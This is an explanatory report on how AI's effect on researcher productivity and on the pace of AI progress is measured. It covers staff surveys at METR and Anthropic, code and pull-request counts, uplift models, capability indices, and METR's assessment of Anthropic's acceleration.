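Because there are so few trials on AI researchers, much of the evidence about their productivity comes from asking them. To estimate how much AI helped last month, a respondent has to guess which tasks they would have done in the same job without it, how long each would have taken and how much the results would have been worth, and nobody can check these guesses.

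### How the wording changes the answer

Respondents asked about their "productivity" can't tell whether to report speed or value. Suppose that without AI, a researcher would have needed four months to do everything they did last month, including a nonessential task such as building a dashboard, but only a month and a half to do equally valuable work. The researcher could truthfully answer 4 times for speed or 1.5 times for value.

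*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a company whose employees all work twice as fast is much better off than one with twice as many employees, because additional people have to coordinate and some work is hard to divide. The essay also warns against using the share of work that AI does to measure productivity. If AI does 90% of someone's work, that person isn't necessarily ten times as productive, because they may spend most of the day telling the AI what to do.

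### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. Asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI, they gave a median answer of 3 times. METR also asked about value in three ways:

- how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
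- how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them;
- what fraction of the value they would have delivered without AI.

The median gains in value were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected the gains in value to be lower than the gain in speed, and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

Someone who answers "two months" should also answer "half the value", but the answers to these two questions didn't match well. METR also expected people to name more copies than months, since copies would have to coordinate, but found no clear sign of this. Respondents may have turned a general impression of how much AI helps into a number without thinking much about the definition.

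METR used the same wording to ask about three dates and got median answers of 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, the rise from 1.3 to 2 is real even though both figures are too high. Respondents gave the 1.3 figure from memory, but it is close to the speed-up that developers in METR's first trial forecast at the time. Those developers were actually slower with AI, so remembering accurately what people believed in 2025 does not show whether they were right.

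METR gave respondents points for suspicious answers, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models of any kind, and removed the ten people with the most points. About a third of respondents had no points. METR considers the answers broadly consistent, but respondents could see that several questions asked about nearly the same thing and may have adjusted their answers to match.

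METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was equivalent to 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence of a large productivity gain because employers get most of the benefit of an employee's work, some respondents offered more than their entire estimated wage, and the salaries were guesses by Claude Opus 4.6. METR suggests a better version in which some respondents actually lose access for a month.

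### Who answered, and who claimed the most

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among its own staff and their contacts. With so few replies, a modest difference in enthusiasm can change the result a lot. If one in ten of the people emailed is an AI enthusiast, and enthusiasts are five times as likely to reply, 36% of respondents will be enthusiasts. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each, which may have attracted some people with no strong opinion about AI.

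METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the trial in which developers had overestimated their speed, so they may have corrected for the same mistake. Alternatively, they may have overcorrected, or their work may suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation, which would mean the other groups overestimated their gains.

Seven people reported gains of at least 10 times on two or more of the value questions. METR looked at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described feats that didn't match METR's impression of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge. These cases are a good reason to distrust the largest claims, but little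 reason to distrust the median, which would be the same if all seven had reported gains of 3 times.

### Seven hours a week

Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 scientists in the US and UK how much time AI saved them, and the average answer was nearly seven hours a week. If a scientist's usual 40 hours of work now take 33, the productivity gain is 21%. METR's median answer of 3 times would mean that a 40-hour week's tasks would have taken 120 hours without AI, a saving of 80 hours. The two groups do different work, and half of METR's respondents regularly use Claude Code. But whether people answer in hours or as a multiple probably matters too, because few people with a 40-hour week will say they save 80 hours.

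The scientists put most of the saved time back into research. The number of hours saved doesn't measure the value of that additional research, or of an analysis that the scientist couldn't have done at all without AI. It also may not account for time spent checking AI's work, which Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) reports takes up some of the time saved. Someone who saves seven hours on code and spends two hours checking it could reasonably report saving either seven hours or five.

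About 41% of the scientists in the study said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. A longer backlog isn't necessarily bad, since a scientist who can test only one hypothesis may do better choosing from twenty than from ten. But Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift towards safer questions. A scientist who saves seven hours by asking questions that AI can easily help with may learn less than before.

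Surveys of expectations provide even less evidence about current productivity, because scientists can expect AI to speed up future discoveries even if it hasn't sped up their own work. OpenAI asked 250 scientists to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and 97.6% expected AI to bring it sooner, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

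### From 1.5 to 4 times at Anthropic

Anthropic has surveyed its own staff several times, and the productivity gains they report have risen quickly. The small surveys in the table come from system cards, the documents Anthropic publishes about new models.

| Date | Who answered | Reported output compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 132 engineers and researchers | average 1.5 times |
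| November 2025 | fewer than 20 heavy users | median 2 times, mean above 3 |
| February 2026 | 16 staff | mean 2.5 times, range 1.3 to 8 |
| March 2026 | 130 staff in research teams | median 4 times |

In August 2025 Anthropic also asked staff to recall their productivity gain in the previous year, which they put at 20%. It recruited 68 of the 132 respondents through internal chat channels and the other 64 by messaging 207 people directly. The 31% response rate to those messages is far higher than METR's 2%, but the answers weren't anonymous, since the first item in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* is the employee's name. Anthropic acknowledged that employees might exaggerate how much its product helps them.

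Respondents said AI slightly reduced the time they spent on each type of task and greatly increased how much they produced. Some reported spending much more time on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code. Others kept working on tasks they would previously have abandoned, so spending longer on a task could be a sign that AI was helping.

By March 2026, staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent estimated their output at about four times what it would be without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording excludes projects that exist only because of AI, but not optional extras within a project, such as a dashboard for an experiment the researcher would have run regardless. "Output" could also mean code, experiments or useful findings.

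The table can't show how fast the gain grew, because each survey reached different people and Anthropic summarised the answers differently. Heavy users probably gain more than their colleagues, and means and medians can differ a lot in small surveys. If five people report gains of 1.3, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 8 times, the median is 2 but the mean is about 3.1.

Amdahl's law gives a rough check on the fourfold figure. For AI to make a fixed set of tasks four times as fast overall, the tasks it speeds up must have taken at least three-quarters of the original working time, even if AI makes them instant. If it makes them ten times as fast, they must have taken five-sixths of the time. That seems possible for someone who mostly writes code, but less so for someone who spends half the week in meetings or waiting for training runs.

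Redwood Research guesses that AI was as useful to Anthropic as making every employee about 1.55 times as fast at everything, and thinks that well-informed employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. It estimates that a true fourfold gain would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.75. The 1.55 figure is a low-confidence guess from outside the company about a model that wasn't publicly available, but it shows how much a careful definition of productivity might change the answer.

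Anthropic also expected the true gain to be somewhat lower than 4 times, partly because many respondents might not have thought about the subtleties of the question. It had seen something similar in the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, when some staff said the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than staff had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. Anthropic noted that it had mainly followed up on positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that staff had underrated.

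### A survey as safety evidence

Anthropic also used a staff survey to help decide whether a model was dangerous. Its February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument relied mainly on the survey of the same 16 staff members. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

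METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) discusses a survey of 16 Anthropic staff. The lowest answer they could give was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had believed there was a 40% chance, Anthropic would have got 16 reassuring answers. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

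Five of the 16 had initially given a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Clearing up misunderstandings is reasonable, but Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk, so anyone who had misunderstood the question in the other direction would have kept their reassuring answer. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups and had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure.

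One of the five participants never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the small sample and the framing, because the key question appeared under a heading about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months.

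METR's more basic objection to the argument was that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for instance if people chose the research direction while AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis. Even if all sixteen answers about replacing an entry-level researcher were accurate, they wouldn't rule that out.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. By then Anthropic had surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents,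 but this time it didn't.

### Can one correct for exaggeration?

Surveys are useful because they are cheap and quick. A company can ask its staff about an unreleased model within days and repeat the questions for the next one, while a randomized trial can take so long that several new models appear before it ends. Surveys can also cover a researcher's whole job, including work that nobody would agree to do without AI.

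The main reason to discount researchers' reports of their own productivity is that surveys tend to give higher estimates than experiments. But as METR points out, most of the relevant experiments took place in 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys in 2025 or later. Better models could explain part of the gap. METR knew of only one study, its own trial of early 2025, that had measured both how much people thought they had gained and how much those same people had actually gained.

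That trial is not a reliable basis for correcting later surveys, because two corrections fit it equally well but give different results for larger gains. Its 16 developers believed that a task that takes 100 minutes without AI had taken them 80 minutes with it, when the measured figure was 119. Real times could therefore be about 1.49 times as long as people believe, or 39 minutes longer. Someone who reports being four times as fast with AI believes that the same task took 25 minutes. Multiplying by 1.49 gives 37 minutes, a speed-up of 2.7 times, while adding 39 minutes gives 64 minutes, a speed-up of only 1.6 times.

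So the correction can't be applied to later tools, even if people are as overconfident as they were in 2025. Their overconfidence may also have changed. Many now have much more practice with AI, which could improve their judgement, but they also run several agents at once, which makes it harder to judge how long any single task takes. Some have heard of the trial and already lower their answers, as METR's staff may have done, so correcting those answers again would make them too low. The trial also measured time on tasks that developers had already chosen, which is a poor basis for correcting an estimate of the value of a month's work.

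METR's second trial couldn't provide a newer figure for correcting self-reports, because METR lost many of the developers and tasks that people expected AI to help most. The 2025 result is still a good reason to suspect that self-reports are too high, but it doesn't show by how much.

Better surveys could reduce the uncertainty. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity at the company, because they may have a more realistic view of what employees' work is worth. Redwood Research would rather ask employees who understand the different definitions in detail, even if they aren't typical of the staff. The two approaches could give quite different results, since a manager sees what a team delivers but may not know which parts would have existed without AI.

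Surveys can also be combined with other evidence. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR reviewed employee surveys alongside data on staffing, computing power and model performance, and interviewed about 15 employees. An interviewer can ask what someone would have done last month without AI, and notice which work the answer describes.

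## Counting code, papers and other output

An *output count* is the number of items, such as lines of code, experiments or papers, that people finish in a given time. It is easy to collect and doesn't depend on anyone's memory, since a software company, for example, can take it from existing records. But a count gives every item the same weight, while the value of the work depends on what each item does for the people who need it. For example, a researcher who deletes 500 lines of faulty code may contribute more than one who adds 5,000 lines.

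### From a line of code to a user

Programmers save their work in *commits*, bundles of related changes. When the work is ready, they open a *pull request* to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the project's main code. From time to time, they publish a numbered version of the project, called a *release*, for people to download and use.

A gain in lines of code can shrink at each step towards a useful release. An agent may write 100 lines where a person would write 50, so twice as much code may do no more. Reviewers may reject a pull request, or approve it with less scrutiny than they used to. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers, and found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for all kinds of pull requests. A merged change is therefore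 weaker evidence than before that a colleague has examined the code. Merged code may also belong to a feature that the project later drops, or to a release that nobody wants.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured these losses among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It tracked how each developer's activity had changed 21 to 30 weeks after adopting an AI tool. For most tools, it subtracted the change for a similar developer exactly one year earlier. The table shows output as a multiple of its level before adoption, first for tools that only complete the line a developer is typing, then for those tools combined with AI agents.

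| Output | Autocomplete only | Autocomplete and agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3 | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 1.5 | 3.9 |
| Commits | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.1 | 1.3 |

Without agents that work unsupervised, commits rose by about 145% and releases by 30%. The usual summary compares the 30% with a 180% rise in commits, which is slightly unfair because the 180% includes those agents. The researchers couldn't isolate the agents' effect on releases.

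Developers may adopt a new tool just when they are about to get busy, which would make any tool appear to increase their output. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, compared with 109% for agents that work alongside the developer.

They also counted new apps. Apple's store received 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, there was no rise in the total use of each month's new apps over their first three months, as measured by ratings or downloads. In Apple's store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The additional apps may be worse, or people may have no more time to discover apps than before. The data can't distinguish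 between these explanations.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within twelve months. The company would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer, which encourages engineers to game the metric. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a 2.09-fold increase.

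AI may not have caused all of this increase. He et al. compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, relative to coworkers in the same month, and estimated that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time in early 2026. It could have come from better models and automated reviewers, or from something unrelated to AI, so the true multiplier could be between about 1.5 and 2.09. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and the lightest users gained nothing, but productive people may use AI more.

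The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, although developers could have hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Additional working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features per developer rose 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold. He and colleagues consider this evidence against metric gaming, but note that none of it measures what the added code accomplishes. More bug fixes could be a bad sign, since the researchers couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or came from the new AI-written code.

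The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but code can stay in place without being useful or easy to maintain. Each reviewer also had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

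### How both results can be true

The two studies roughly agree on pull requests per developer, which rose 2.1-fold at the company and 2.5-fold on GitHub. Demirer and colleagues also counted releases and downloads, where most of the gain disappears, while He and colleagues did not follow the code past merging and reversals.

Suppose a team merges 20 pull requests and publishes one release a month. With AI, it merges 40 sound pull requests a month, reverts no more of them than before, and still publishes one release. If customers don't care about the new features, downloads won't change either. If they do care, each release is worth more than before, but the number of releases doesn't reflect that. The app-store data have a similar gap because they cover only new apps, not improvements to existing ones.

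Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The *elasticity of substitution* measures how well one can replace the other. It is zero if they are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as they become more interchangeable. Their best estimate is 0.25, so additional code adds little without additional human effort. With their other estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59%.

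The model holds human effort at the later stages fixed, but developers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing, and agents increasingly help with the later stages too. The losses could therefore shrink as tools improve.

### Papers and books

Research papers go through a similar series of steps, from submission to acceptance to use by other researchers. Submissions to ICLR have grown, but so has the field, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of AI alone. Anthropic's six-month trial with social scientists found no increase in papers.

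The evidence on books is better. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Reimers and Waldfogel, who found that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell. Readers can still gain if they can find the good books. For example, if 10 of 100 new books used to be good and now 15 of 300 are, the share of good books has halved, but there are five more of them. The same could be true of papers, although finding the good ones takes expert time.

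### Code and agents at Anthropic and OpenAI

Engineers at Anthropic merged about the same amount of code per day from 2021 to 2024. In the second quarter of 2026 they merged eight times as much. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain and says it doesn't reward people for lines of code. It also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that staff have far more new ideas than they can pursue.

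In one case Anthropic reports the effect of Claude's output as well as the amount. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors in the company's API by a factor of one thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic presents it as work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the estimate is of uplift on a new task.

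OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) mostly measures how much the company's researchers use agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as more than three days of research output for every human day. But OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, so an agent left running for 24 hours counts as three workdays even if it achieves nothing.

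Experiments per active experimenter also reached their highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power grew significantly over the same period, so researchers might have run more experiments even without agents. It also expects overall progress to speed up by less than the increase in these counts.

The company thinks agents' success rate on researchers' tasks could be a more useful measure, though it is harder to build. That rate generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

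### From eight times the code to researcher uplift

*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output, with computing power held fixed. (The pace of AI progress also depends on computing power, so it is a separate quantity.) Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer researcher uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold increase in code. The simplest version of the model is

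*U* = *M*^β,

where *U* is researcher uplift, *M* is the factor by which code output rose, and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β to 0.5, roughly the median of what people told Kwa was reasonable, which gives 8^0.5 = 2.83. This is the square-root formula from METR's example of the engineer who writes documents and code. It assumes that AI helps only with code and that researchers still spend half their time coding.

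Uplift depends heavily on β, the share of their time that researchers used to spend coding. It is 1.87 for a β of 30% and 4.29 for a β of 70%.

The formula also assumes a particular relationship between code and other work, such as planning experiments and interpreting results. Kwa relaxes this with a more general production function, a formula for how inputs combine into output:

*Y* = [β*C*^ρ + (1 − β)*N*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

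Here *Y* is useful research output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of other work, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between *C* and *N*. The simple formula is the case where σ approaches 1. Kwa calculated how much more code researchers would have to produce per hour of coding to end up with eight times as much code, if they divide their time optimally.

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
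|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Uplift barely changes because two effects nearly cancel out. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move time out of coding, so the company gets eight times the code only if coding has become enormously faster. That speed-up frees a lot of time for other work. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times the code.

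The cancellation is a coincidence of the number eight. For values of σ near 1, Kwa shows that changing σ has an effect proportional to

−ln *M* + (ln *M*)²/2,

which is zero when ln *M* = 2, or *M* ≈ 7.4. At other values the answer is less stable. If code output had risen twentyfold, the same model would give an uplift of about 3.4 with σ at 0.5 and about 5.2 with σ at 1.5. A company that repeats the calculation next year may not get such a convenient result.

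At the other extreme, code and other work could be perfect complements, useful only in fixed proportion. Even if coding then took no time, researchers could only move the half of their day they used to spend coding into other work. That would double their other work, so they could use only twice as much code. Kwa rules this case out because it makes an eightfold increase impossible. Kwa also considers values of σ below 0.5 unlikely because they would require implausibly large speed-ups.

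This seems to conflict with Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25. Both could be right, because Demirer and colleagues measured something different, how well earlier output replaces human effort in making software. But if 0.25 also applied to research, coding would have to be about 270 times as fast per hour to explain the eightfold increase. A simpler explanation would be that researchers produce much more code than their research needs, and Kwa's model assumes that they don't.

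### Is eight times the code really eight times as much?

AI may write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their code was about 1.83 times as long when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If the same factor applies at Anthropic, code output corrected for length rose by a factor of 4.4, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.09. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code. The uplift is then 2.33 to 2.66 without the length correction and 1.84 to 2.08 with it.

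Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the next quarter. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period, and Kwa's impression is that newer models aren't much wordier. This is a reasonable argument about the recent growth, but the code may already have been wordy in late 2025.

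Some of the code may do new things that hardly matter. Kwa's examples from METR include two Cadillac tasks: diagramming the dependencies between a project's tasks, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check. The general model allows for some of this, since it gives additional code less and less value when σ is low. But if half of Anthropic's code were worthless, the simple formula would give an uplift of 2 even if none of the code were wordy.

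People may also write code because they enjoy it. Suppose coding becomes five times as fast, and researchers raise its share of their time from 50% to 80% because it has become fun. They produce eight times as much code but only 0.4 times as much of everything else. In the simple model, their useful output rises to √(8 × 0.4) = 1.79 times its earlier level, but someone who saw only the code count would calculate √8 = 2.83. If the researchers had kept coding half the time, the increase would have been √5 = 2.24 times.

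The eightfold figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it could mislead if product engineers gained more than researchers, or if occasional contributors stopped coding. On the other hand, the model includes only AI's help with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, and that 2.5 times is a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on one measure. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code, and the simple formula gives an uplift of about 1.6.

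Rush's objection seems strong, because modest versions of two problems that Kwa accepts as plausible are enough to bring the estimate below 2. Anthropic could settle part of the disagreement by measuring how many lines its old and new code use for the same function, and what share of its researchers' time now goes to coding.

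## Measuring whether AI progress itself has sped up

*Acceleration* is the pace of AI progress divided by its pace in an earlier reference period. If a company's models used to gain 15 points a year on some scale and now gain 30, the acceleration is 2, whatever the cause. If AI makes a company's researchers 2.5 times as productive, its models won't necessarily improve 2.5 times as fast. The researchers also need computing power to test their ideas and train the finished models, and being more productive doesn't give them more of it.

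One way to estimate acceleration is to calculate how much researcher uplift should speed up progress. Another is to measure how fast models are improving and then try to work out why.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that

algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Here algorithmic progress is the pace at which researchers find better ways to build and train models, labour is how fast researchers work, and compute is the computing power they have for experiments. Each is a multiple of its old level. Doubling both labour and compute doubles algorithmic progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by 1.46.

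Kwa (2026) put the uplift of 2.83, inferred from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, into this formula and got 2.83^0.55 = 1.77. Greenblatt started from the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey and got 1.75. The larger uplift gives a slightly smaller speed-up because Greenblatt's calculation has another step. Four to the power 0.55 is 2.14, but Greenblatt thinks only about two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The other third comes from training models with more computing power, which faster researchers don't speed up. Overall progress is therefore

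2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 × 1 ≈ 1.76,

which Greenblatt gives as 1.75. Kwa's figure covers only algorithmic progress, and the additional step would reduce it to 1.51.

The exponents matter more than this step. Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, with compute making up the rest. The table shows how fast overall progress would be in each case.

| Labour exponent | Progress with uplift of 2.83 | Progress with uplift of 4 | Uplift needed to double progress |
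|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.51 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.71 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

In April 2026 Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift of roughly 40, about ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt's formula gives that figure only if the labour exponent is about 0.25. Greenblatt was very sceptical of the estimate, and noted that the required uplift would be around 8 under a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

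AI's contribution can also be much smaller than the total speed-up. Kwa points out that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold while uplift reached 3.52, research input would be 5.1 times as large, but AI's labour would account for only a factor of 2. (Progress might still rise by less than that, because the formula ignores the fact that new ideas get harder to find.)

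### Putting old and new models on one scale

Measuring progress directly requires a scale that covers both old and new models, but most benchmarks saturate too soon. A *capability index* combines many benchmarks into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes a widely used one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) explains how the group built a similar index for mathematics. It assumes that the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

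*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(θ − *b*))),

where θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Suppose *a* is 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, a model one point better has a 73% chance, and a model two points better has an 88% chance. A program then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the results.

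This makes it possible to compare two models even when no single question is informative about both. For example, a 2023 model may fail every hard question and a 2026 model may solve every easy one. Models from the years between solve some questions of each kind and fail others, and their results show how much harder the hard questions are.

The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a different choice wouldn't affect the acceleration, which is a ratio of two slopes. But it does matter whether ten points at the bottom of the scale represent as much progress as ten points at the top. Suppose three models, released a year apart, score 100, 110 and 130, so the yearly gain doubles. Another index might rank them in the same order but score them 100, 115 and 130, which would show no acceleration. Test results alone may not show which scale is better.

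### Finding a change in slope

The simplest test for acceleration fits two straight lines that meet at a *breakpoint*:

score = *k* + *mt* + *n* × max(0, *t* − *t*₀),

where *t* is time and *t*₀ is the date of the breakpoint. Scores rise by *m* points a year before the breakpoint and by *m* + *n* afterwards, so the acceleration is (*m* + *n*)/*m*.

The result can depend heavily on the breakpoint. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic fitted such lines to its own version of the index, the AECI, which also uses internal benchmarks. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. With the breakpoint at the next Opus model, 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

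The earlier slope barely changes because it is based on many models, but the later slope more than doubles because the second line now covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The later slope therefore depends almost entirely on how good one model was. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend.

Epoch AI used a stricter test in April 2026. A flexible curve can fit past data well even if the trend hasn't changed, so Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and compared how well they predicted the results of later models, mainly those from the next six months. The curves ranged from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI ran the test on the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), the mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML,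 a machine learning benchmark.

The first three showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for all other models. Scores jumped when reasoning models arrived in 2024, and reasoning models' scores have since risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the test can't establish the exact rate.

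A single straight line best predicted progress on WeirdML. The benchmark allows only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes any change hard to detect. But the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, so progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

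A combined trend can also accelerate when none of its parts does. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the example of leading AI companies' combined revenue. Excluding Google's Gemini, it grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. The highest index score across all companies can accelerate in the same way if a faster-improving company overtakes the leader.

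### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, avoids this problem by studying one company. It also covers unreleased models, though METR did not test them itself. The interviews and data review ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free.

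METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast on the AECI since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, which means the pace nearly tripled. Most of these alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the estimate again depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

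The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offers two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the other developers' models could be distorting the comparison. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, and measuring against a slower period gives a larger acceleration.

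The unreleased models helped METR distinguish a lasting change in pace from a single jump. METR could include them on the chart by dating each model from when most Anthropic employees got access to it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos Preview with no change in pace afterwards, but thinks the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 Anthropic had published in a system card.

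dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, rather than 1.9 times, also fits quite well. If that is right, progress has still sped up, but extrapolating from 1.9 would overestimate future models.

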